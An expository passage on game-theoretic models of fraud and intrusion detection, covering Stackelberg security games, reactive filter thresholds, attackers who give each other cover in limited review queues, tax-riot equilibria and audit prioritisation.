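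Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the leader's best strategy against several follower types is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With one type, the leader can use a linear program, which computers solve quickly, to find the best strategy that makes the follower choose each action, then keep the best of these. With several types, the leader has to consider combinations of responses, one from each type, and 14 types with four actions each have about 268 million combinations. Personnat and colleagues showed that if the number of leader actions is fixed, the number of combinations that can occur grows only polynomially with the number of types, so the problem is hardest for leaders with many options.

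Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) developed the DOBSS algorithm for these games in *Playing Games for Security*. The older approach merges all the types into one follower, whose actions are all the combinations of the types' actions. DOBSS keeps a separate payoff table for each type and weights it by the type's probability. A yes-or-no variable marks whether a type uses a given action, and constraints allow a "yes" only for a best response to the leader's strategy. The leader's payoff contains products of these variables and the leader's own probabilities. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable, which leaves a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for commercial software. In the worst case the software still has to search every combination, but it can usually rule out large groups of them at once.

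Paruchuri and colleagues tested DOBSS on games in which a patroller visits two of several houses and a robber of unknown type chooses one house to rob. With three houses, the older exact method could handle only seven types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 10 seconds. With seven houses, DOBSS ran out of time on almost all games with more than eight types. The tests ran on a Pentium 4 desktop, but faster hardware does not remove the exponential growth in solution time. At the time, Los Angeles International Airport was testing a security scheduling system built around DOBSS.

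The tests also compared committing first with playing a Nash equilibrium. There was no difference with two or three houses, but with four, the best Nash equilibrium gave the patroller almost 8% less than the best commitment. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) found that in many games about guarding targets, the best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy, but that this is often not true when an attacker can hit several targets at once.

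Roussillon and Loiseau's game is easier to solve because the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The defender only has to know the most that each type can gain, not which attack achieves it. One linear program can therefore find the best policy without considering every combination of the types' responses. Ties between attacks are harmless for the same reason. In general Stackelberg games, however, De Nittis and colleagues warn that a leader who wrongly expects followers to break ties in its favour can lose an arbitrarily large amount.

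This shortcut still works if the defender always loses a fixed multiple of what the attacker gains. It fails if the multiple varies between attacks, for example because some frauds bring the thief little but take weeks to clean up. Li and colleagues proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard for games about guarding targets in which the two sides can value the same target differently. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) lists as unsolved whether an algorithm can always find an equilibrium of such games in polynomial time, even when each guard protects a single target.

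### Wrong type probabilities

The min-max property protects the defender against any choice of attack by the types it expects, but not against wrong type probabilities. In the loud and quiet example, the type 1 policy is best when type 2 makes up less than 70% of attackers. Between 70% and 85%, the defender should flag everything, and above 85% it should flag only quiet attacks, with probability 0.375. Estimating 69% instead of 71% hardly changes the defender's expected loss, but honest users who behave like the quiet attack are never flagged at 69% and always flagged at 71%.

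Larger errors about the mix of types raise the defender's loss considerably, especially when the defender overestimates the share of type 2. A defender who believes that the types are equally likely when type 2 makes up 90% loses 8.8, compared with 7.75 under the best policy. If the defender instead believes that type 2 makes up 90% when the types are equally likely, the loss is 9.75 rather than 7.2.

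Attack records can cause this kind of mistake. When the types are equally likely, type 1 uses the loud attack 40% of the time in equilibrium, because if it used it more often, the defender would flag every loud attack. Type 2 always uses the quiet attack. Therefore, 80% of recorded attacks would be quiet, and a defender who attributed all of them to type 2 would flag everything and lose 8 instead of 7.2. Roussillon and Loiseau's training method avoids this only if each past attack is labelled with the correct type.

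A defender can also learn by trying different policies and watching the responses. How well this works depends mostly on whether it knows each type's payoffs. Personnat and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payoffs but not the probabilities of the types. They give a method whose total shortfall, compared with always using the best policy, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even if the defender sees only the attackers' actions. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) study a defender that knows neither the payoffs nor the probabilities. They construct games with only a few actions and types in which seeing actions alone is nearly useless, because the good policies occupy a tiny region and every policy outside it produces the same responses. With payoffs stored as 32-bit numbers,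 the shortfall can reach the order of $2^{64}$. If the defender finds out each attacker's type afterwards, the shortfall again grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

The constructed games are extreme, and a fraud team that knows criminals want money starts with much more information than the defender in those games. But both papers also assume that attackers respond only to the current policy. A patient attacker could avoid its favourite attack for a while to mislead the defender.

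A defender who doesn't trust any estimate can minimise its loss against the worst type instead of its average loss. In the loud and quiet example, it does this by flagging everything, which guarantees a loss of 8. That is 0.8 more than the minimum average loss if the types are equally likely, but 1.2 less than the type 1 policy would lose if only type 2 turns up. Flagging only loud attacks, with probability 0.2, is almost as safe. The defender then loses 8.4 against either type, but only 0.4 of that comes from false alarms, so honest users are far better off.

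## Thresholds that tighten as attacks increase

So far the defender has chosen its policy first and the attackers have responded. Attackers A and B could therefore ignore each other, because nothing A did on a given day changed the threshold B faced. If the defender instead adjusts the threshold after watching the attacks, A's actions can change the threshold B faces.

Suppose the defender sees the scores of A's and B's items before choosing a threshold. If only B attacks, with a score of 1, the defender lets B through because stopping B alone is not worth the false alarms. If A also attacks, with a score of 2, the defender prefers a threshold of 1, which stops both. A gains nothing by attacking, and B's items, which would otherwise have got through, are blocked. This happens because A disguises its items by lowering their score. If A left them at a score of 4, the defender could stop them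 with almost no false alarms and would still let B through. Once A lowers its score below about 2.38, the defender does better to block both attackers.

A's disguise thus creates an externality for B, even though the two don't compete for the same money. This externality reaches B only through the threshold, and it exists only because the defender moves second.

### The slower side leads

Whether a defender moves first or second depends largely on how often it updates its filter. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best to write emails that get past the current version. If the defender retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, they do best to consider how many emails will get through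 after the filter has reacted. The spammers are then the leaders in the Stackelberg game, and the defender is the follower.

In practice, the defender's speed depends on how soon it learns of the attacks. A shop that learns of fraud only when a cardholder disputes a payment may be weeks behind even if it retrains its classifier every night.

Leading can be profitable for people who act together. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off at the same time, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen. A single driver who logged off would have lost income without changing the price.

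Zhou and colleagues describe two models, from 2010 and 2011, in which the attacker leads, but both treat the attackers as a single player. With several attackers, the result depends on whether each one considers only its own losses from a tighter filter or the other attackers' losses as well.

### Four attackers and a filter that reacts

In an invented example, attackers can't change their items' scores and choose only how many items to send. The scores of attack items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of $t$ lets through a share $t$ of them. Honest items mostly have low scores, and a share $(1-t)^2$ of them score at or above $t$. The defender loses 1 for each unit of attack volume that gets through and would lose 0.5 by flagging all honest traffic. If the attackers send a total volume of $Q$, the defender's loss is

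$$L(t) = Q\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives a pass rate of $t = 1 - Q$, where $Q$ is the total volume, so every extra item makes the filter stricter for all attackers.

Each unit costs $c = 0.2$ to send and earns 1 if it gets through. Attacker $i$, who sends $q_i$, earns

$$q_i\,(1 - Q - c).$$

Sending slightly more brings in $1 - Q - c$ per extra unit but lowers the pass rate for everything the attacker already sends, which costs $q_i$ per extra unit. An independent attacker stops when the two are equal, that is, when $q_i = 1 - Q - c$. This condition is the same for every attacker, so all $n$ of them send the same amount, and

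$$q_i = \frac{1-c}{n+1}, \qquad Q = \frac{n(1-c)}{n+1}, \qquad t = \frac{1+nc}{n+1}.$$

Together they earn $n(1-c)^2/(n+1)^2$. These are the formulas of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

Four independent attackers each send 0.16, or 0.64 in total. The defender lets 36% of it through, and the attackers earn 0.102 together. A coordinated group chooses the total $Q$ that maximises joint earnings, $Q(0.8 - Q)$. It sends 0.40, gets 60% through and earns 0.16.

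The independent attackers would all earn more if they all sent less, but none has a reason to do so alone. If each sent 0.10, as in the group's plan, each would earn 0.04. An attacker who then raised its volume to 0.25 would earn 0.0625, while the other three would drop to 0.025 each.

| Independent attackers | Total volume | Threshold | Honest items flagged | Attack volume that passes | Attackers' joint earnings | Defender's total loss |
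|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or one coordinated group | 0.40 | 0.60 | 16% | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.249 | 0.142 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 36% | 0.240 | 0.120 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 41% | 0.230 | 0.102 | 0.435 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 53% | 0.198 | 0.053 | 0.463 |
| Very many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 64% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.480 |

Four independent attackers lead the defender to use a much stricter filter than the group does, one that flags 41% of honest items instead of 16%. The attacks that get through don't reveal this difference, because their volume is similar in the two cases, at 0.230 for the independent attackers and 0.240 for the group. With very many attackers, even less gets through, but the defender's total loss is higher still. At the best threshold, the total loss is $Q - Q^2/2$, which increases with the attack volume $Q$ up to $Q = 1$.

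The group and the independent attackers cause nearly equal direct harm only because the cost of sending happens to be 0.2 per unit. The harms would be exactly equal at a cost of about 0.23. If sending were free, 0.25 of the group's volume would get through and only 0.16 of the independent attackers'. At a cost of 0.5, the order would be reversed, with 0.19 for the group and 0.24 for the independent attackers. The independent attackers send more in all these cases, so they face the stricter filter and cause the defender the larger total loss.

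### When it pays to react

If the defender commits to a threshold in the same example, each unit earns $t - 0.2$ regardless of what the other attackers send, so the externality disappears. If the attackers can send at most 1 unit in total, they send all of it at any threshold above 0.2, and the defender loses more than 0.52. At 0.2 they break even, and if they send nothing, the defender loses 0.32, all from false alarms.

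That is less than the 0.435 it loses by reacting to four independent attackers. But the commitment is hard to maintain. The filter flags 64% of honest items while no attacks arrive, and the defender's best response to no attacks would be to switch it off. If the defender does so, the attackers return.

Against a coordinated group, the defender also loses 0.32 by reacting, so it has no reason to prefer either order. With a cost of 0.1 per unit, the better order depends on whether the attackers coordinate. The defender loses 0.405 if it commits to a threshold of 0.1, compared with 0.349 if it reacts to a group and 0.461 if it reacts to four independent attackers. A group limits its attacks because it bears all the harm from a stricter filter, and the defender can benefit from that restraint by moving second.

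Zrnic and colleagues found a case in which both sides prefer the agents to lead. A decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, multiplying each measured feature by a weight and adding the results. The agents can shift their features by up to a budget $B$ to raise their predictions. In an example with one feature of true weight 1 and a budget of 2, a decision-maker who leads expects the full shift of 2 and lowers the weight to 0.2. The agents raise their predictions by 0.4, and the manipulation adds 0.4 to the decision-maker's loss. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker lower the weight further. The weight is then 0.5, the agents gain 0.5, and the added loss is 0.25.

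This result depends on the agents acting together, which Zrnic and colleagues model as a single player who chooses the average shift for the whole population. In a large population of independent agents, no one agent would noticeably affect the weight, so each would use the full budget of 2. The decision-maker would respond with a weight of 0.2, and both sides would be back at 0.4. The result also depends on the regression having no constant term, which could have subtracted a shift common to everyone.

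A second model avoids that problem because only agents who deserve a negative classification manipulate their features. In simulations where these agents had a budget of 2 and made up half or nine-tenths of the population, both they and the classifier did better if the agents moved first. The order of moves made no long-run difference when the agents made up one-tenth of the population or when the budget was 1. The simulations again treated these agents as a single player, so the results show how well a reactive filter does against a coordinated population.

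### Simulated attackers around a defensive wall

In the simulations by Wei and colleagues mentioned earlier, the best boundary seemed to change with the number of attackers. The simulations were designed to compare the two orders of moves. Each item has two measurements, which for normal items follow a two-dimensional bell curve centred on $(0,0)$ with variances of 1 and 2. A single attacker's items start around $(6,6)$, far enough from the normal items that the defender could easily separate them. In the runs with three attackers, the other two attackers' items start around $(-7,-7)$ and $(-6,6)$.

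An attacker chooses an attack strength $s$ between 0 and 1 and moves all its items that fraction of the way to the centre of the normal data. A strength of 0 leaves them where they were, and a strength of 1 puts every item exactly at the centre. The defender draws a "defensive wall" around the centre and accepts only what is inside. The wall serves as the threshold, with distance from the centre as the score, and a larger wall is a looser filter. Wei and colleagues describe the size of an oval wall by the share $\alpha$ of normal items it encloses, so the false-alarm rate is $1-\alpha$. The defender's payoff is

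$$-100\,(\text{error rate on normal items} + w \times \text{error rate on attack items}),$$

where $w$ is the relative cost of letting attacks in.

An attack item that gets inside the wall is worth $k$ to the attacker, minus a penalty that depends on $d$, the distance it has moved. The payoff is $k - a\log(d+1)$ in the logarithmic version, $k - ad$ in the linear one and $k - e^{ad}$ in the exponential one, and it never falls below zero. As distance increases, the penalty grows more and more slowly in the first version, at a constant rate in the second and faster and faster in the third. Wei and colleagues searched for the equilibrium on a grid, varying wall size and attack strength in steps of 0.01.

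| Attackers and penalty | Share inside the wall, defender leads | Attack strengths | Share inside the wall, defender follows | Attack strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, logarithmic | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| One, linear | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| One, exponential | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Three, logarithmic | 0.71 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.43, 0.56, 0.39 |
| Three, linear | 0.38 | 0.72, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.44, 0.58, 0.45 |
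| Three, exponential | 0.20 | 0.80, 0.89, 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.44, 0.58, 0.41 |

In all six pairs of runs, the wall is larger and the attacks are milder when the defender follows. With three attackers, a defender who leads rejects 29%, 62% or 80% of normal items, depending on the penalty, while a defender who follows rejects only 11% or 12%.

The defender's payoff may explain this. In the runs with three attackers, $w$ is 10, so accepting all attack items reduces the payoff by 1,000, while rejecting everything, including normal items, reduces it by 100. If the attackers moved all their items to the centre, a defender who could still react would reject everything, and they would gain nothing. They therefore have to stop well short of the centre. A defender who moves first can't tighten its threshold afterwards, so it has to set a tight one in advance.

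Wei and colleagues also tried diamond-shaped walls, which were again larger in every run in which the defender followed. With three attackers, the one starting around $(-7,-7)$ hardly attacked, with a strength of 0.00 or 0.01 in every run, although its penalty was never the harshest of the three. It had the furthest to travel, and Wei and colleagues conclude that a diamond wall can discourage some attackers entirely. The third attacker's strength of 0.98 in the linear run with the defender following looks like a misprint. It would put that attacker's items almost exactly at the centre, yet the wall is the largest in any of the diamond runs.

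### Why one attacker and three cannot be compared

The two sets of runs differ in much more than the number of attackers and their starting positions. The relative cost of accepting an attack is 20 with one attacker and 10 with three. With three attackers, the penalty weight $a$ falls from 4 to between 1.25 and 1.75 in the logarithmic version and from 1.5 to 0.25 or 0.5 in the linear one, but rises from 0.75 to 4 or 4.5 in the exponential one. The maximum value of an item, $k$, is 7 with three attackers. Wei and colleagues do not give it for one attacker, but it was probably higher. In the linear run with one attacker, a typical item moved about 6.1 units, for a penalty of about 9.2, so it would have been worth nothing with $k = 7$.

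Some of the printed values can't be right. In the exponential version with $k = 7$ and $a = 4.5$, an item loses all its value once it moves 0.43 units, but the reported strength of 0.80 would move a typical item of the first attacker almost 6.8 units.

The linear run with three attackers has a different problem. When the defender leads, the second attacker's reported strength is not a best response to the reported wall. The wall encloses 38% of normal items, and the attacker's strength of 0.78 leaves its items clustered around $(-1.54,-1.54)$, with practically all of them outside. By the printed formula, a strength of 0.95 would get nearly all of them inside, with a value of about 4.6 each. The direction of the results is consistent and has a plausible explanation, but the exact sizes are unreliable.

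Wei and colleagues based their detection method on the follower's approach and recommend walls that enclose 60% to 80% of normal items, more cautious than the follower's walls in the simulations. They tested it on 25,192 network connections from a 1999 dataset, about 40% of them intrusions, with labels for only 100 or 150 connections at a time. On average, nearly 90% of the connections inside the walls were normal. The attackers could not respond to the defence under test, as with Brückner and Scheffer's archived mail.

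### A joint plan described as competition

There is a further difficulty with the runs in which three attackers lead. Wei and colleagues write that the attackers act non-cooperatively, and that each leader assumes the other leaders will not respond to it. Their formula describes something else. If $h(s_1,\ldots,s_m)$ is the wall the defender draws after seeing all the attacks, and $A_i$ is attacker $i$'s payoff, they choose the strengths that solve

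$$\max_{s_1,\ldots,s_m}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i\big(s_i,\, h(s_1,\ldots,s_m)\big).$$

A coordinated group would maximise the sum of the payoffs, which corresponds to the 0.40 in the volume example, whereas independent attackers send 0.64. The same formula appears in Xi's slides, *A Game Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Machine Learning*, so it is unlikely to be a typesetting error.

The problem does not affect the runs with one attacker, where the sum has only one term, or those in which the defender leads, because each attacker's payoff then depends only on its own strength and a wall already in place. But the walls of about 0.89 are what a following defender would draw against three attackers with a joint plan. Independent attackers would probably attack harder and face a smaller wall, as they do in the volume example, though the simulations do not show how much smaller. Comparing leading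 with following therefore also means comparing independent attackers with coordinated ones, which is likely to make following look better than it would be against independent attackers.

For truly independent attackers, the strengths $s_1^*,\ldots,s_m^*$ have to satisfy a separate condition for each attacker:

$$s_i^* \text{ maximises } A_i\big(s_i,\, h(s_i, s_{-i}^*)\big) \quad \text{for every } i,$$

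where $s_{-i}^*$ stands for the strengths of all the others. Each attacker anticipates how the wall will react to its own attack, takes the other attacks as given and ignores what the reaction costs the others. The result is a Nash equilibrium among leaders.

Such an equilibrium may not exist. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2014), in *An Existence Result for Hierarchical Stackelberg v/s Stackelberg Games*, point out that even some fairly simple games with several leaders have none. The usual existence proofs need each leader's problem to have a particular shape, which it often loses once the follower's reaction is included. *Solving Quadratic Multi-Leader-Follower Games by Smoothing the Follower's Best Response* (2018) proves that an equilibrium does exist for a class of games with quadratic payoffs and bounded choices.

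Kulkarni and Shanbhag identify another such case, in which maximising a single function is legitimate. The function has to be a potential, meaning that whenever one leader changes its own action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that leader's payoff. If a potential exists and has a maximum, that maximum is an equilibrium. The volume example has one:

$$(1-c)\sum_i q_i - \sum_i q_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} q_i q_j .$$

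The sum of the attackers' earnings is the same expression with the last term doubled. Attackers $i$ and $j$ each lose $q_i q_j$ because of the other's volume, and the sum includes both losses, while the potential includes $q_i q_j$ only once per pair. With four attackers, maximising the potential gives a total volume of 0.64, and maximising the sum gives 0.40.

The payoffs in the wall simulations have no obvious potential function, but one could still look for an independent solution with a grid search. With 101 possible strengths for each of three attackers, there are about a million combinations. For each one, the program would compute the defender's best wall and then check whether any attacker could gain by changing its own strength, given that the wall would move in response. If at least one attacker could gain in every combination, there would be no equilibrium on the grid unless the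 attackers randomised.

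## Limited review capacity and the cover attackers give each other

Attackers hinder each other when a filter tightens as attacks increase, but they help each other when people with limited time have to check what it flags. For example, an online shop may have fraud analysts who review flagged payments before refusing them. If the analysts can check only so many a day, each additional attack makes them less likely to reach any particular one, so attackers give each other cover even without coordinating.

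### Ten attackers and 100 reviews

In an invented example, a shop's analysts can review 100 payments a day, and the filter flags 80 honest ones. Each attacker sends 20 payments, and the filter flags all of them. The analysts review flagged payments at random and always recognise fraud. Any payment they don't reach goes through. An attacker gains 1 from each payment that goes through and loses 1 for each one the analysts catch, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of review is below one half.

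With $k$ active attackers, the chance of review is $100/(80+20k)$. It falls to one half with six attackers, so attacking is profitable only when at least seven are active. The table also covers a stricter threshold, which flags 140 honest payments.

| Active attackers | Chance of review, 80 honest flagged | Earnings per attacker | Chance of review, 140 honest flagged | Earnings per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
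| 1 | 100% | −20 | 63% | −5 |
| 3 | 71% | −8.6 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 63% | −5 | 45% | 1.8 |
| 6 | 50% | 0 | 38% | 4.6 |
| 7 | 45% | 1.8 | 36% | 5.7 |
| 10 | 36% | 5.7 | 29% | 8.2 |

Suppose ten people could attack, and the filter flags 80 honest payments. A lone attacker loses everything, because the analysts can check all 100 flagged payments, including the attacker's 20. If the other nine attack, joining them earns 5.7 a day. "Nobody attacks" and "everybody attacks" are therefore both Nash equilibria. No number in between is stable, because with one to five active attackers, each would do better to stop, and with six to nine, anyone still inactive would do better to join.

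Which equilibrium occurs depends on what the attackers expect each other to do. If the other nine each attack independently with the same probability, an attacker expects to gain by joining in once that probability exceeds about 58%. A rumour that the analysts are overwhelmed could therefore prompt enough attacks to overwhelm them.

The stricter threshold weakens deterrence and makes such a wave easier to start, because the extra honest payments it flags take up reviews that would otherwise have gone to fraud. Four active attackers are now enough instead of seven, and joining becomes profitable once the others attack with a probability of about 24%. If all ten attack, 141 fraudulent payments a day get through instead of 129.

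More generally, let $C$ be the number of reviews, $H$ the number of honest items flagged, $a$ the number of flagged items per attacker, $g$ the gain from an item that passes and $f$ the penalty for one that the analysts catch. Attacking pays if

$$H + ka > C\left(1 + \frac{f}{g}\right).$$

A lower threshold raises $H$ and so favours the attackers, unless it also catches attacks that previously went unflagged. Suppose each attacker also sends 10 payments that score below the original threshold. At that threshold, three active attackers are enough. A lower threshold that catches those 10 and flags only 20 more honest payments raises the number needed to four. Whether a lower threshold helps the defender depends on how much fraud it adds to the queue for each honest payment it adds.

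### Tax riots

Economists have studied the same trap in tax collection. *Tax Riots* (Bassetto and Phelan, 2006; published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2008) models a government that wants to tax the rich to help the poor but can audit only a fixed share $\bar\pi$ of households. Each household has a high or a low income. Nobody gains by pretending to be rich, so the government audits only households that report a low income. If a share $m$ of households reports a low income, each of them faces an audit with probability $\min\{1, \bar\pi/m\}$. A government that can audit 2% of households will catch 4% of liars when half of all households report a low income, and only 2% when they all do.

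Bassetto and Phelan proved that, with enough households, the tax plan that works best when everyone is honest has another equilibrium in which everyone claims to be poor. The falling chance of an audit contributes to this, but their proof requires only that the chance doesn't rise. The plan also becomes more generous to the poor, relative to the rich, when more people report low incomes, which makes lying more rewarding. A shop would add a similar incentive if it relaxed its checks whenever the queue grew long.

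They also looked for plans without the bad equilibrium. One makes honesty the best choice whatever other people do, but it has to give the poor much less help. Under another, low-income households bet, in effect, on whether others are lying, and the reward for lying is removed if anyone takes the bet. This plan comes close to the best outcome, but it relies on people predicting each other's behaviour very precisely, which is hard for taxpayers and probably harder for a shop's customers.

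### Real queues and deliberate flooding

How much cover real attackers give each other depends on how much of the queue they make up. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security team may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than 51% of them false. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. The two figures almost certainly rest on different definitions of a false alert, since the first would leave thousands of genuine alerts every week.

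If 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, a queue of 30,000 contains three of them. Ten times as many attackers would barely change the chance that a given alert is reviewed, because nearly all the alerts come from honest activity. This doesn't rule out a second equilibrium with many attacks, since a defender in the "nobody attacks" equilibrium would also see a low attack rate. But a wave of attacks would have to be enormous to noticeably lower the chance of review, unless attackers can easily produce many alerts.

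Attackers can often exploit a defender's limited review capacity. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) described the channel between an intrusion detector and its human operator as a target, because it has a fixed capacity that an attacker can fill. *RADAMS* (2021) models attackers who mix real attacks with feints, which need fewer resources and exist only to set off alerts. In its example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong passwords while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The operators are too busy with the failed logins to respond to the temperature alerts in time.

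A lone attacker could do the same to the shop by sending decoy payments. If decoys cost nothing and carry no penalty, just over 100 of them make the attack profitable, and 180 provide as much cover as nine other attackers. Any other attacker would also benefit from the decoys without paying for them.

The 2008 paper's defence limits how quickly alerts reach the operator, but is designed to let through those that fit together into a plausible attack. This keeps the queue short as long as the software correctly identifies which alerts belong together. Without such help, analysts take shortcuts. Ndichu and colleagues describe them suppressing whole categories of alert or skimming by severity, and a capable attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots. The example with 100 careful reviews a day is therefore probably too optimistic for an overloaded team.

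### Which items to review

If analysts review the highest scores first, attackers can exploit the predictable order. Suppose they disguise their payments so that the filter still flags them, but with slightly lower scores than the 80 honest payments it flags. The analysts check the honest payments first and have 20 reviews left for fraud. Three active attackers are then enough to make attacking profitable, compared with seven under random review. If all ten attack, the analysts catch 10% of the fraud, compared with 36% under random review.

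Yan, Li and colleagues studied this problem in hospitals, where employees sometimes open medical records they have no legitimate reason to read, in *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018). At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a workday, triggering more than 30,000 alerts. The journal version is *Database Audit Workload Prioritization via Game Theory* (2019).

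Yan and colleagues model the problem as a Stackelberg game between an auditor, who moves first, and many potential violators, who each choose a record to open or open none. Each access triggers at most one type of alert, such as the alert for an employee and a patient who share a last name. The auditor has a total budget $B$, and checking an alert of type $t$ costs $C_t$. The auditor goes through the types in a randomly drawn order and spends at most a fixed amount $b_t$ on each. Yan and colleagues call these caps thresholds, but they are limits on review effort, not score cutoffs.

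If the day brings $Z_s$ alerts of each type $s$, the budget left for type $t$ is

$$B - \sum_{s \text{ before } t} \min\{b_s,\; Z_s C_s\}.$$

The auditor checks as many alerts of type $t$ as the remaining budget and the cap allow, and the chance of catching a violation of that type is the average share of its alerts that are checked. Suppose the auditor can make 10 checks and there are two types with 10 alerts each. In a fixed order, the first type uses up all the checks, so an attacker can use the second with no risk of being caught. If a coin toss decides the order, both types have a detection rate of one half. The caps prevent an unusually busy type from using up the budget, which should also limit the damage from flooding.

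The auditor tries to minimise the violators' combined expected gains when each plays a best response. With the caps fixed, a linear program finds the best probabilities for the orders. But seven alert types have 5,040 orders, so the method starts with one and keeps adding orders that improve the result. To find the caps, it starts with high ones and shrinks them, individually or in groups, as long as this helps. Yan and colleagues proved that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with only one permitted order. In a small artificial game with five violators and four alert types, their method came within 1% of the optimum on average after trying about 2.5% of the possible caps.

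Yan and colleagues then used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's access logs from 2017, with 50 employees who could each open any of 50 patients' records. The seven alert types averaged about 420 alerts a day in total. A budget of 90 checks was enough to deter all 50 employees. In a similar test with 1,000 German credit applications and 100 potential fraudsters, larger budgets also deterred everyone. Checking alert types in a fixed order, most harmful first, did very poorly in both tests because violators could predict it. However, the employees' choices came from the model, and the researchers picked the rewards and penalties themselves.

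*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* also uses a randomised policy, but one that changes with the state of the queue. It assumes the attacker knows which alerts the defender has already investigated.

The model of Yan and colleagues has many violators, but they give each other no cover because its detection rates count only honest alerts, on the assumption that attacks are a negligible share of the total. By their figures, employees who share a last name and an address with a patient set off about 15 honest alerts a day. A violation of this type gains the employee 24 if it succeeds, loses them 15 if the auditor catches it and takes 1 to carry out, so it is worthwhile when the chance of an audit is below 59%. If the auditor checks 10 of these alerts, a single violator faces a 63% chance and has no reason to attack. If ten employees attack on the same day, the chance drops to 40% and all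 of them can expect to gain. The budget of 90 checks therefore supports an equilibrium in which nobody attacks, but there may be another in which many do.

### Announcing who comes first

In *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024) show that announcing the order of enforcement can remove the bad equilibrium. In their basic model, a government can collect by force from only some of the people who owe tax. If it chooses among non-payers at random, there is one equilibrium in which everyone pays and another in which nobody does. If it announces a ranking and works down it, the people at the top pay because they would certainly face collection otherwise. The next group then knows the government will have capacity left for them, so they pay too, and so on down the list.

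The shop could do the same if it knew its ten suspects. It would rank them publicly and review their payments before anyone else's. The first five send at most 100 payments between them, so they can't escape review whatever the others do. Once they stop, the analysts have time for the other five. Honest payments come last, so their number no longer matters. If the shop put all 80 honest payments first, the remaining reviews would cover only one suspect at a time, and deterring all ten would take ten steps of reasoning. Kapon and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments rarely think more than two or three steps ahead.

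A field experiment tested a practical version of this approach with 13,432 people in a district of Lima who were late with their property taxes. The district could seize money from about 400 bank accounts a month. It enforced as usual for half the taxpayers. In the other half, each week's 400 highest-ranked non-payers got a clear deadline, on average six weeks away, and others moved up the ranking as people paid. Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from this half, or 7.5% more after a correction for large payments, with almost the same number of seizures (533 against 531). People in the lowest priority group became slightly less likely to pay.

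The district already collected most of its taxes, so the experiment shows that a credible place at the front of the queue speeds up payment, but not that a ranking can end a tax riot. Taxpayers also can't change their place in the queue by taking a new name, whereas a fraudster can open another account and a hospital employee can choose which alert to set off. An announced order is therefore suitable when it is based on characteristics that attackers can't change, but a random order is safer when they can change them.

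### Adding capacity

With more than 140 reviews a day, the shop could make attacking unprofitable even if all ten attackers were active. But on a normal day, with only 80 flagged payments, the analysts would be idle over 40% of the time. Each additional potential attacker would require another 10 reviews a day, and under the stricter threshold the shop would need more than 170 for the original ten. Doubling the penalty would also work, because an attack would then be profitable only if the chance of review were below one third, and 100 reviews already keep it at 36%. However, the shop has little control over what happens to a thief after it refuses a payment.

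Emergency rules do less harm when honest behaviour is predictable. In an example from Bassetto and Phelan, each of a million people has a 50% chance of a low income. The share with a low income will almost never exceed 50.2% by chance. (They put the odds below one in a million, but the normal approximation gives about one in 30,000.) The government can threaten to impose the highest possible tax on everyone who reports a low income if more than 50.2% of people do so. This makes a tax riot pointless, and the government almost never has to carry out the threat. If a recession could make nearly everyone poor, however, the threat would sometimes fall on honest people, and Bassetto and Phelan prove that removing the bad equilibrium then lowers welfare.

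The shop's version would be to refuse every flagged payment its analysts don't reach on days with more than 120 flagged payments. Attacking would then be unprofitable, however many people tried it. The rule would cost the shop nothing on days without attacks, unless an event such as a holiday sale produced enough flagged honest payments to trigger it. A vandal could also trigger it with a few dozen decoys.

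Automated review can add capacity without idle staff, but it helps less when many attackers are active. Much of the software removes alerts that are probably harmless before people see them. DeepCASE, one of the systems that Ndichu and colleagues review, cut analysts' workload by about 90% in its evaluation. Suppose similar software closes 90% of the shop's honest alerts and, by mistake, 2% of the fraudulent ones. The number of active attackers needed for attacks to be profitable rises from seven to ten, so they still profit if all ten attack. With that many active, fraudulent payments fill most of the queue, so removing honest ones can't shorten it much.

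If a model reviewed every flagged payment, each attacker's chance of review would no longer depend on the others. In the example, the model would only have to catch more than half the fraud to make attacking unprofitable. But the computing power required can again limit how many payments are reviewed. *CORTEX* (2025) notes that systems in which AI agents investigate alerts use a lot of computing power, while statistical models that use less can fail on unfamiliar patterns. Ndichu and colleagues suggest using language models only for important or uncertain cases, which again means choosing what to review.

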